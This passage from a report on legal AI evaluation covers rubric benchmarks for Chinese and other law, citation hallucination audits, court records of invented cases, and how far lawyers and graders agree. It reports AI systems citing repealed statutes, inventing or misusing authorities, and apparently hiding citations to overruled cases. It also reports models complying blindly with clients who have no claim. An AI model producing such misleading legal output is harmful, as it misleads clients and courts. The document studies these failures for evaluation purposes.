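Some of these errors were about dates. When the researchers examined low-scoring answers from six models, they found that all except DeepSeek had cited old or repealed versions of statutes. The paper's text attributes this error to the GPT models in particular, but its table also marks it for Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi. The table doesn't show how often each model made the error.

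China is a good place to look for this problem because its new Civil Code replaced nine laws on 1 January 2021, including those on contracts, property and marriage. Decades of judgments and articles cite the repealed laws, so a model may well have seen the old article numbers more often than the new ones. The researchers also blame out-of-date training data, though they did not test this.

When drafting, models did worse for plaintiffs than for defendants. The researchers attribute this to "blind compliance", such as preparing a lawsuit for a client who has no right to sue, or filing it in the wrong court. A plaintiff's lawyer has to decide whether, where and against whom to sue, while a defendant's lawyer can mostly respond to the other side's choices.

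### LexRubric

*LexRubric*, published in June 2026, contains 649 questions. Of these, 473 come mainly from real requests for legal advice, and 176 are examination questions that experts wrote for the benchmark. The advice questions average 22 criteria each and the examination questions about ten. The criteria cover six dimensions and carry weights from −10 to +10, as in PRBench.

The researchers began with 872 questions and tested the rubrics on three Qwen models of different sizes. They flagged any question on which a larger model did not score clearly higher than a smaller one. Experts then repaired the rubric with help from an AI tool, or the researchers dropped the question. This process catches vague criteria, but it also removes questions on which the smaller model gave the better answer. The final benchmark will therefore tend to favor larger Qwen models.

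Kimi K2.6 scored 75.21% and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 75.12%, which is effectively a tie. Four older or smaller legal models scored below 20%. The other 14 models all scored above 56%, and their averages on each dimension show where they failed:

| Dimension | Number of criteria | Average of 14 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety | 500 | 47% | 22–73% |
| Legal accuracy | 3,947 | 59% | 38–70% |
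| Completeness | 1,505 | 64% | 53–74% |
| Reasoning and logic | 4,151 | 70% | 61–79% |
| Task compliance | 1,641 | 81% | 75–87% |
| Clarity and structure | 593 | 91% | 86–95% |

Ethics and safety, which includes avoiding overconfident or misleading advice, has the lowest average score. But it has only about one criterion per advice question, so a single deduction can change the score a lot. The legal accuracy results are more reliable because they are based on eight times as many criteria. No model scored above 70% on legal accuracy. All 14 models wrote clearly, including those that got much of the law wrong, so a client would learn little about an answer's accuracy from its clarity.

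Most of the strong models did better on the examination questions than on real requests for advice. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 82% on the examination questions and 73% on the real requests. Examiners supply the relevant facts and few others, while members of the public may omit relevant facts and include irrelevant ones.

### PRBench's legal tasks

Scale AI's PRBench covers far more jurisdictions. Its legal tasks span 12 areas of law and have 9,092 criteria, with a median of 17 per task. Lawyers wrote all the questions, but 47% are written as if by a user with no legal expertise. In about 30% of PRBench's tasks, the user and a model exchange several messages before the final response, and only the final response is graded.

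Akyürek and colleagues used software to sort the questions by place and found 114 countries and territories, as well as 47 U.S. states and territories. These counts include the finance tasks. Even if the benchmark's 1,100 tasks were spread evenly, each country would have only about ten, so the overall score is very weak evidence of how well a model knows any one country's law.

The experts were encouraged to hint at the relevant jurisdiction in their questions. This makes the criteria less subjective and helps to separate gaps in legal knowledge, such as misstating Ontario law after correctly identifying the jurisdiction, from failures to identify the jurisdiction, such as assuming that a Canadian user is in New York. The legal accuracy category covers both choosing the applicable law and stating it correctly. A separate category for handling uncertainty rewards stating assumptions, asking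 questions or explaining how the answer would change on different facts.

In November 2025, the best model scored 50% on all the legal tasks and 37% on the hardest 250. Web search raised some models' scores on the hard tasks and lowered others'. OpenAI's o3 rose from 35% to 40%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 30% to 26%. Akyürek and colleagues think the models whose scores fell relied too heavily on search results instead of building a coherent answer. These figures come from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

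By late October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led the legal leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* page with a score of 61.56%. That score seems to cover all 500 tasks, since the older models' scores match the paper's results for the full set. On Scale Labs' overview page, two other Meta models ranked second and third. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, so an independent rerun would be useful.

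The newest models from two other leading developers scored no higher than their older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, compared with 49.0% for GPT-5, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.6%, compared with 52.3% for Opus 4.6. It seems unlikely that these developers' models have not improved at legal work in a year, given the gains on other legal tests. The newer models may write in a way that earns fewer points from these rubrics, such as by giving shorter answers that leave out optional details. Scale AI has also published the tasks and rubrics, so any developer could have trained on them.

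Some criteria may also be out of date. The rubrics are from 2025, and if a statute has changed since then, a model that correctly states the new rule will lose points. This probably affects few of the 9,092 criteria after only a year, but the number will grow, and the most up-to-date models will lose the most points as a result.

### Writing criteria for changing law

The simplest solution is to state the place and relevant dates in the question. If a question says "I was injured in Louisiana on 5 August 2024", only one limitation period is correct, and a grader needs only one criterion to check it. Vals AI's Legal Research Bench similarly tells the model to answer as of a given date. Stating these details is the best way to test whether a model knows the law, but it can't test whether the model would notice if they were missing.

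Another option is to leave them out and reward the model for asking, as PLawBench does in its consultation questions. A rubric can also accept a conditional answer, such as "two years in Louisiana if the accident happened after 1 July 2024, and one year if it happened earlier." An invented rubric for the question "How long do I have to sue the driver?" could allow both:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
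| Asks for the state, or says that the period depends on it | +3 |
| Asks for the accident date, or says that the period may depend on it | +3 |
| Gives a correct period for at least one named state and date range | +2 |
| Gives one period as if it applied everywhere | −4 |

The answer "You have two years" scores −4/8, or −50%, although it would have earned full marks if the question had named Louisiana and August 2024. Asking only for the state and the date scores 6/8, or 75%, and a correct conditional answer scores 100%.

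A score of 75 per cent may seem generous for an answer that contains no law. Asking questions is the right first step in a conversation, but in a single-response benchmark the client cannot reply. The model could learn to end every answer with standard questions. A simulated client who answers questions is a better test, because the model has to use the answers.

Conditional answers are harder to grade. The third criterion above isn't self-contained, because the grader would need to know the limitation periods of 50 states, past and present. The rubric's author could list the periods for a few likely states, but if a model chose a different state, the grade would depend on the grader's own knowledge.

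The lawyers who wrote LexRubric's criteria first agreed on eight standards for recurring problems, and three of these deal with missing or uncertain information. The standard on information seeking separates questions that have enough context from those that lack a key fact, which the model should ask for. The standard on cross-jurisdiction adaptation separates three situations:

| The applicable law is | Example | What a good answer does |
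|---|---|---|
| Stated | The client says the accident was in Florida | Applies Florida law |
| Important but not stated | The client mentions only "the accident" | Points out the gap and doesn't assume a state |
| Irrelevant to the task | The client wants a letter shortened | Shortens the letter |

The examples are invented, but they show why the last situation belongs in the standard. Without it, a rubric could reward a model for raising jurisdiction in every answer, even when doing so only wastes the client's time.

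The standard on uncertainty separates doubts that the client could resolve from those she couldn't. If the accident date is missing, the model should ask her for it. If two appeal courts disagree about a rule, the model should tell her that the law is uncertain. If there is no real doubt, it should give a definite answer rather than hedge.

These are sensible standards, and other benchmarks could copy them. However, LexRubric isn't a strong test of the jurisdiction standard, because its questions concern Chinese law and only 20 of the 649 fall in the category that includes cross-border compliance. It also reports scores by dimension, not by standard, so its results don't show how often models assumed the wrong jurisdiction.

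Criteria can still expire. A benchmark could record a jurisdiction, a start date, an end date and an authority for each criterion. When Louisiana changed its limitation period, the editor would have added an end date to the old criterion and written a new one. The old criterion would have to be kept because it would still apply to earlier accidents.

Rewriting the criteria would not cost much. Having lawyers prepare 872 questions for LexRubric cost about $154,000, or $177 each. At that rate, replacing a tenth of the 649 questions in the final benchmark would cost around $11,500. Finding out which questions are out of date is harder, because someone has to watch for changes in every area of law the benchmark covers. For PRBench, this would mean following the law of more than 100 countries.

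Changing the criteria also breaks the comparison with earlier scores. If a new model scores three points higher after the criteria change, the gain may come from the new criteria. The benchmark's owner could rerun the old models, but developers eventually withdraw them. The owner could instead tell every model to answer under the law as of 1 January 2026. Scores would then stay comparable, but after a few years the benchmark would mostly test outdated law, and a model with web search would have to ignore any newer law it found.

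### New cases in EU law

Case law changes with each judgment, and models may know little about recent decisions. *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, of which five were well-established decisions that lawyers often cite and five were recent. Two models each received 50 paragraphs from these judgments, along with the passages those paragraphs cited, and stated the legal rule in each paragraph. A final-year law student and a researcher with a doctorate in law rated the resulting 100 statements.

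Under the rubric, raters first check whether a statement is a legal rule at all, then rate qualities such as conciseness and fidelity to the judgment from 1 to 3. They gave statements from established cases an average overall score of 2.66, compared with 2.35 for statements from recent cases.

Fidelity scores were almost the same for both groups, at 2.97 and 2.94, so the models understood the recent paragraphs about as well as the others. They were worse at turning the recent ones into concise general rules. The largest difference was in source independence, which means stating the rule without relying on references to the legal source.

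Xu and colleagues chose the two groups to see whether models benefit from having memorised famous cases. Memorisation could explain the gap, since textbooks and later judgments have restated the established rules many times. But the legal experts suggested that the two groups of judgments also differ in structure, and the study can't separate these explanations. The sample of ten judgments is also small, and several statements from the same judgment are not independent evidence.

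Automated grading can hide the effect of a case's date. GPT-OSS, one of the two models that wrote the statements, also graded them, and its grades did not differ significantly between established and recent cases. Human raters did see a gap, which a benchmark relying on this grader would have missed.

### Advice to the public

Lawyers know which state they are in and can look up a doubtful answer, but many members of the public can't check what a model tells them and may have nobody else to ask. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the U.S., found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

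Vals AI and the funder NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on questions of state law. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, published in November 2026, they worked with legal-aid experts to write 504 scenarios about the law in California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia. The published results cover half of these, and Vals AI is keeping the rest private. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the tested models could ask it questions and search the web. An automated grader scored each conversation against the experts' rubrics.

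The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for referring the person to a specific service, such as a local legal-aid office or a court's self-help centre. Twenty-one of the 23 models named a national directory in at least 70% of their final answers. A directory is some help, but the person still has to work out which listed office serves her area.

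Referrals depend on place and date even more than limitation periods do. Two people in the same state may need different offices because they live in different counties, and an office can close or stop taking eviction cases without any change in the law. This makes the criteria hard to keep current, and an outdated rubric could have marked some correct answers as failures. But outdated criteria are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large, especially since the models so often gave a national directory instead of any local office.

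Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.37%, and the next two models were within the margin of error. No model reached 80%, the threshold Vals AI set for a dependable first point of contact. But a single threshold may be the wrong test. If referrals were worth 20% of the points, a model could score 40% on referrals and 90% on everything else and still reach 80%. It would explain the law well but leave most people without a suitable place to go. A separate minimum score for referrals would prevent this.

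Sacra's *Vals AI* page lists Next Ladder Ventures among the investors in Vals AI's $40 million funding round in August 2026. The two partners are therefore not independent of each other, but this gives them no obvious reason to favour any of the 23 models. The use of GPT-5 to simulate the client is a bigger limitation. Unlike GPT-5, a frightened tenant may not follow a clear explanation or answer questions about their problem, so real people might get less help from the same models.

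### From one legal system to another

Two benchmarks can rank the same models in opposite order even when both cover one country's law. On Chinese law, GPT-5.2 scored five points higher than Qwen3-Max on PLawBench but 18 points lower on LexRubric. PLawBench's prompts included instructions for each type of task, while LexRubric's contained only the user's question. GPT-5.2 did especially badly on LexRubric's legal accuracy criteria, scoring 38%. That score may understate how much Chinese law the model can apply, because it may not cite the relevant articles unless the prompt asks for them.

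Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. On PRBench, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 45% and Kimi K2.5 scored 44%. On LexRubric, Kimi K2.5 scored 17 points higher than the standard version of GPT-5.2. Knowledge of Chinese law probably explains some of the difference, but the two benchmarks also differ in language, grader and type of question. The two SaulLM models scored only 9% and 6% on LexRubric. This may be partly because their developers trained them mainly on law from outside China, but they are also older than most of the other models.

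Some skills should carry over between legal systems. A model that can pick out the important facts in a confused Chinese client's story can probably do the same with a Brazilian client's, and clear writing is useful everywhere. Knowledge of statutes is much less likely to transfer, and it was the weakest part of case analysis on PLawBench. According to its paper, PLawBench also leaves out tasks that lawyers do in other systems, such as writing legal memos. Working across several systems is a further skill, and the products in Vals AI's October 2025 study mostly did worse when a question involved more than one jurisdiction.

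A high score on a Chinese benchmark is some evidence that a model can handle legal problems in general, but very weak evidence that it knows Texas law. Likewise, a low score on that benchmark doesn't mean the model will do badly on Texas law.

A better test of transfer would keep the facts, the language and the form of the rubric the same and change only the applicable law. The four limitation questions about Florida and Louisiana are a small example. A model that always answers "two years" would get two of them right, but it would get a perfect score if the benchmark included only accidents from August 2024.

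## Audits of invented and unsupported citations

Some studies set aside most of the rubric and check only whether an answer's statements are correct and its sources are real and support them. Stanford researchers ran the best-known of these audits, on systems that are now out of date. Artificial Analysis has since added a narrower check to LAB-AA, and courts have built a large record of filings that cite invented cases.

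### Kinds of citation failure

Suppose someone asks whether the U.S. Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It does, under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. The five answers below all state this correctly and differ only in what they cite. The first, third and fifth are examples from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), and the other two are additions.

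| Authority cited | Problem |
|---|---|
| *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) | None |
| *Harlow v. Dade County Clerk* (2016) | No such case exists |
| *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) | A real case, but about police questioning |
| A 2014 federal appeals court decision recognising the right | Real and relevant, but binding in only one region |
| None | The reader has nothing to check |

A rubric with the single criterion "States that the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage" would give all five answers full marks. A longer answer, such as a memo with 12 correct statements and 12 worthless citations, would likewise earn every content point. Its reader would discover the bad citations only when she or her opponent looked up the cases.

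An overruled case usually does more harm than one that merely isn't binding, because the answer built on it is often wrong too. LexisNexis's research product, Lexis+ AI, once described a California decision on vehicle searches, *Arturo D.*, as good law. It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, which is the case that overruled *Arturo D.*

Invented cases are the easiest of these failures to catch, since searching for the name takes a minute. A lawyer has to read the case and compare it with the claim to catch an unsupported citation. Magesh and colleagues argue that this difficulty may make unsupported citations more dangerous than invented cases.

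### The Stanford audits

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested general-purpose models on questions about U.S. court cases. The models hallucinated, or gave false information, between 58% and 82% of the time on average. The study did not cover products that search a legal database before answering.

Companies were already selling such products, which use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a collection for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

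RAG can fail when its search returns a document that shares words with the query but doesn't help answer it. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. Another judge wrote the opinion, and it wasn't notable.

For the second audit, Magesh and colleagues prepared 202 queries:

| Type of query | Number | Example |
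|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A bar exam question about a lawsuit over a plane crash |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A question assuming that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular 1994 opinion |

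Forty of the queries came unchanged from LegalBench and a bar exam course, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest. They had tried only one query before they registered the set publicly, so they couldn't pick questions they knew the products would fail.

They coded the responses by hand. A response was incorrect if it contained any false statement. If it was correct, they checked whether its key statements had citations and whether the cited sources supported them. This gave three outcomes:

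| Outcome | Responses included |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct, with valid sources for the key statements |
| Incomplete | Refusals, irrelevant answers, and correct answers without sources |
| Hallucinated | Answers with a false statement, and correct answers whose sources don't support them |

Sources that had been overruled or came from the wrong jurisdiction counted as unsupportive. A partly correct answer counted as correct if nothing in it was false, so an answer could leave out half the relevant law and still be "accurate". All-pass scoring, by contrast, fails an answer that misses any rubric item.

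Another person coded 48 of the responses without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels matched 85.4% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI both belong to Thomson Reuters. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered from memory and was told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. With 202 queries, the 95% margin of error is roughly five or six points, so sampling error does not explain Westlaw's higher rate.

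Ask Practical Law AI has a hallucination rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to give a usable answer. Among complete responses, about 46% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. An audit that reported only the hallucination rate across all responses would make a product look safer for refusing difficult questions.

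Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to be wrong. If every word carried the same risk, Lexis+ AI answers as long as Westlaw's would contain hallucinations about 26% of the time. On that rough assumption, length explains about half of the gap in their hallucination rates.

The errors also had different causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found suitable documents but misread them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. For example, it attributed a promise about users' property rights to a court, when the judge was only describing the defendant's announcement. In another answer, it claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do.

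False premises caused less trouble than the researchers had feared, with some exceptions. *AI on Trial* (2024), Stanford HAI's summary of the audit, describes one product that accepted that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell* and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. In fact, she joined the majority, and the case had nothing to do with copyright.

### The vendors' objections and the revision

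The first version of the study by Magesh and colleagues did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which was a poor substitute because it searches only guidance articles by the company's own lawyers, while the Westlaw product searches cases and statutes.

Thomson Reuters granted access to Westlaw's product after the first results came out, and the researchers ran the queries on it in late May 2024. They also rechecked every hallucination they had recorded, which changed the accuracy of Ask Practical Law AI by one point. The revision tested Thomson Reuters more fairly, but its results were worse for the company because Westlaw's product hallucinated about twice as often as the other two products.

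LexisNexis narrowed its promise when it released a new version of its product: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free." A citation meets this standard if it links to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a product that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every query would also meet it.

They are right that this standard is nearly useless to a lawyer. But their rate counts invented authorities together with every other kind of false statement, so it can't show how often LexisNexis broke its narrower promise. Only one of the 20 hallucinations in the study's tables involves an authority that doesn't exist, a supposed paragraph of the bankruptcy rules in an answer from Westlaw. These examples suggest that the products mostly misused real authorities, but they are not a random sample, and the study also mentions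 an outside report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025 before that year began.

According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), the legal researcher Damien Charlotin tracked changes in vendors' advertising and found that most of the main vendors overclaimed and later backed down, at least implicitly.

A fairer objection, which the researchers accept, is that the queries were harder than a lawyer's ordinary work. They were testing vendors' claim that RAG had solved the problem, and did not try to estimate how often everyday queries go wrong. A failure rate of one in six is ample evidence against the claim "hallucination-free", but it shouldn't be taken as the rate for ordinary work.

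The figures are also dated. Magesh and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025, but they ran the last queries in May 2024. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the range of 17% to 33% in the present tense for legal research systems that use RAG. The products have changed a great deal since May 2024, so their current rates could be higher or lower.

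### Newer counts

Companies have published much lower figures, partly because they count different errors. In October 2024, Harvey reported the share of sentences that contained a hallucinated claim on tasks with several long documents. It counted only factual claims that the documents could disprove and left out reasoning errors, the largest cause of Westlaw's failures in the Stanford study. A system of models found the errors, and people reviewed its judgments.

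The last column below shows the chance that a 30-sentence answer contains at least one such error, calculated from Harvey's rates and assuming errors occur independently.

| System | Sentences with a hallucination | Answers of 30 sentences with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's assistant | 0.2% | 6% |
| Claude | 0.7% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | 1.3% | 32% |
| Gemini | 1.9% | 44% |

Rates of 1.9% and 44% could describe the same answers, although 44% sounds far more alarming. Harvey's own 0.2% is about three sentences out of 1,688, so a couple more errors would have changed it a lot.

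The most recent figures come from LAB-AA, whose first version, in July 2026, graded documents only on the rubric. Harvey's studies with lawyers then found that hallucinations strongly affected which documents the lawyers preferred, so Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey to add a separate check. It compares each document with the client's file and sorts any errors by severity. A material hallucination would mislead a reader on a point of substance, while a minor one is a real error that is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation.

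In November 2026, OpenAI reported an average of 0.03 material hallucinations per assignment for Astra for Law, 0.06 for the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Over the benchmark's 120 assignments, that is about four, seven and 71 errors. The difference of three or four errors between OpenAI's two models could easily be chance, although OpenAI points out that Astra for Law had roughly half the rate of the ordinary model. The gap between OpenAI's models and Claude is far too large to be chance.

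OpenAI also described Claude as the best of its competitors on this measure. By early December, the leaderboard showed Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max at 0.36.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 best illustrates why a rubric for content isn't enough. It met 96.0% of the lawyers' criteria, the highest share among the 15 leading entries, but also averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per assignment, the most in that group. In total, its documents made about 200 misleading claims that the files didn't support.

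The count leaves out minor errors, which can still embarrass a lawyer who files the document. More importantly, checking an answer against the client's file can't show whether a case the agent cited from memory exists, or whether the agent described it accurately. OpenAI introduces its figures with a warning that a lawyer can lose her reputation over "a single invented citation", but the figures mainly measure whether the agent reported the client's documents faithfully. Vals AI's source check on Legal Research Bench is closer to an audit of citations, since it tests whether each link leads to the authority claimed.

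It would be tempting to put Astra for Law's 0.03 beside the 17% for Lexis+ AI and conclude that hallucinations have fallen by more than 80%. The two studies differ in almost every respect that affects the number:

| | Stanford | LAB-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Difficult legal research questions | Documents based on a client's file |
| What the figure is | Share of responses with any hallucination | Average number of hallucinations per assignment |
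| Errors counted | Any false statement or unsupportive source | Only those that mislead on substance |
| Compared with | The law and the cited sources | The client's file |

Claude's 0.59 is also an average number of errors per document, which can't be converted into the share of documents with an error. If the 71 or so errors fell at random, about 45% of the documents would have at least one, and if they were concentrated in a few documents, the share would be much lower. To measure progress since 2024, someone would have to run the Stanford queries, with updated answers, on current products and code the responses in the same way.

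### Court records

Court decisions provide evidence from real filings. *AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, is a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. Readers can send him cases.

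The legal AI vendor Vaquill reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. It had 149 in June 2025, 690 in mid-December and 1,455 in May 2026. These totals imply that the database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day since then. The rate did not appear to rise further in the summer of 2026.

Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, records ten instances of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, mainly because the lawyers had defended the false cases instead of correcting them.

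None of this gives an error rate, because calculating one requires the total number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody records. That number is probably large and growing. A November 2026 news item from Stanford HAI reports that more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. Those signs don't prove that AI was used, and even a reliable figure for two counties would be weak evidence about the rest of the world.

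An error also enters the database only if an opponent or judge spots it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. Invented cases are more likely to meet these conditions than unsupported citations, because an opponent who can't find a case will say so, while a misdescribed case may look like ordinary bad lawyering. The records therefore can't show which kind of error is more common, and they are no better for comparing models, because courts often don't know which model the party used.

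eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) considers whether the growth comes from better detection, and asks why, in that case, people haven't found many more cases from earlier years. It is a good question, but courts seldom reopen old filings to look for false citations. A judge who has learned to check will catch new ones and leave the old ones alone. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that about 90% of an estimated 712 decisions dated from 2025, and this is what either explanation would predict.

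The court records show that both lawyers and people representing themselves still file invented citations, years after the first scandals. UNC Law Library quotes a new court rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A benchmark that checks only whether a case exists would not test whether it is accurately cited.

### How a rubric can treat citations

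A rubric needs a way to find bad citations and a rule for what they cost. Benchmarks have mostly differed over the cost.

Deducting points for invented citations keeps everything in one score, but good marks elsewhere can outweigh the deduction. The deduction also depends on how the criterion is worded. If "Contains an invented citation" carries a three-point deduction, an answer with five invented cases loses no more than an answer with one. Deducting three points for each invented case fixes this, but then an answer can avoid the deduction by citing nothing.

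A separate source score, like the one in BigLaw Bench, stops good content from hiding bad sources. But a vendor can ignore it and advertise only the content score, and a buyer who sees both scores still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Automatic failure is harder to ignore, and it suits court filings. But the checker's mistakes add up over the citations in an answer, as a grader's do over the criteria in all-pass scoring. Automatic failure also favours answers with fewer citations. If each of a model's citations had a 98% chance of being sound, an answer with three citations would pass 94% of the time, and one with ten would pass 82% of the time. A rubric can counter this by naming the main authorities an answer must cite.

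None of these rules works if nobody notices the bad citation. Nagl wants graders to resist answers that raise their scores by citing fake authority, and proposes that code should check the evidence. Looking up each citation in a legal database is the obvious first step, but it catches only one of the failures:

| Check | Invented | Unsupported | Overruled | No source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | Yes | No | No | No |
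| Check whether later courts rejected it | Yes | No | Usually | No |
| Read the cited passage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Require a named authority | No | No | No | Yes |

If the database used to check citations lacks unpublished or foreign decisions, some real cases will look invented. A fake case can also look real, because judges who punish lawyers for citing fake cases often name those cases in their decisions. A search for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases in *Mata*, can therefore find a genuine court document. A checker has to match the name, court, date and citation to the case itself.

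Citators, the services that track how later courts have treated a case, need similar care. Westlaw's red flag means a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the answer cites it for. The Stanford researchers also noticed that Westlaw's AI product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected the product was suppressing citations to flagged cases. An answer like that would pass any check of citations alone, even though it contains bad law.

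Reading the passage is the slowest check, but it is the only one that tests support directly. A model grader can do some of this reading if it has the text of the case and doesn't rely on memory. Nagl warns that a quotation shows only that a passage exists, not that it meets the criterion. Software could sensibly look up every citation, and a lawyer could read the few on which the conclusion depends. In the marriage example, the software would reject *Harlow* and accept *Miranda*, but the lawyer would reject *Miranda* on reading it.

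## Agreement among lawyers and between lawyers and model graders

Two lawyers who read *Miranda* would both reject it as authority for a right to marry, but they might disagree widely about the quality of a whole memo. A model grader can't consistently match lawyers who disagree with each other, so its agreement with lawyers is best judged against how well lawyers agree among themselves.

### How far lawyers agree

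In a 1968 study, 17 U.S. law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. Nagl reports that a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58. Reliability is roughly the share of variation in grades that reflects real differences between the essays, so about 40% of the variation came from differences between professors and other noise.

Averaging several graders removes much of this noise. If one grader has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ similar graders has reliability

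$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Starting from 0.58, three professors would reach 0.81, seven would reach 0.91, and all 17 would reach 0.96, the figure the study found. A benchmark that checks its model grader against one lawyer therefore uses a much noisier standard than one that uses a panel.

In a more recent German study, 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts from a mock exam for beginners. They had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On the German scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. If the grades followed a bell curve, two correctors chosen at random would differ by about two points, which is still a lot for a student near a grade boundary.

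Grading schemes help correctors agree. In another German mock exam, the spread in scores was 5.25 points among correctors without a scheme and 2.94 points among those with one. But a British study found that shared criteria did not make law marking consistent unless the markers also met to compare their standards. The three reviewers of German case solutions in BenGER reached a reliability of 0.63, only slightly higher than that of the professors in 1968.

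Some of the noise has nothing to do with law. Nagl cites studies in which graders gave higher marks to longer answers, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Graders also move towards a mark they have already seen, so a lawyer who checks a colleague's marks will seem to agree with them more than if she had graded the answers independently.

### Why lawyers disagree

Suppose the homeowner with the failed wall asks when her time to sue began. Some courts count from the day the builder finished, others from the day the owner discovered the fault. An answer argues for the discovery date, cites one case and mentions tolling in a single sentence. Two lawyers could give this answer different marks for several reasons:

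| Source of disagreement | Example | Can a rubric remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled law | One lawyer thinks the court will count from completion, the other from discovery | Only by choosing a side or accepting both |
| Defensible alternatives | They read the owner's emails differently on when she discovered the fault | Only by accepting both readings |
| Weighting | One cares most about the deadline, the other about the authorities | Yes, by fixing the points |
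| Severity | Both find the reasoning thin, but one gives it 7 out of 10 and the other 4 | Mostly, with yes-or-no criteria |
| Vague criteria | They differ on whether one sentence "adequately discusses" tolling | Mostly, with more specific wording |

High agreement shows that graders can apply a criterion consistently, but not that the criterion is correct. A rubric can therefore hide a disagreement about the law. For example, if lawyers disagree about when a period began, a rubric might still include the criterion "States that the period began on completion". Two lawyers grading an answer that gives a different date would both mark the criterion as not met, and the answer would lose the points even if it was defensible.

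A grader's severity is hard to detect when no one else grades the same answers. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), seven law-faculty experts, one per subject, graded 189 answers that models wrote to questions from Japan's bar exam. The answers averaged about 37 points out of 100 in constitutional law and about nine on the Civil Code. The models may have been much worse at civil law, or the civil-law expert may have been much harsher, and the scores can't show which.

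The German rule on defensible solutions offers one way to handle disagreements about the law. Under two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court, examiners may not mark a defensible answer wrong just because it takes the other side of an open question, and courts review this in full. Examiners have much more freedom in judging how persuasive or well organised an answer is, so two examiners may give the same answer different marks. Courts intervene in those judgments only for faults such as misreading the script or applying different standards to different candidates.

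A benchmark could copy this rule by accepting either starting date if the answer gives serious reasons for it. That works well for an exam, but a good argument for the discovery date won't help the homeowner if most courts in her state count from completion. A rubric for legal advice should accept either position only if the answer also warns her of the conflict and tells her which date is safe.

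### What kappa measures

Many studies report agreement as kappa, the chance-corrected measure that the Stanford audit also used. Suppose two lawyers check the same 100 criteria:

| | Lawyer B: met | Lawyer B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer A: met** | 60 | 10 |
| **Lawyer A: not met** | 10 | 20 |

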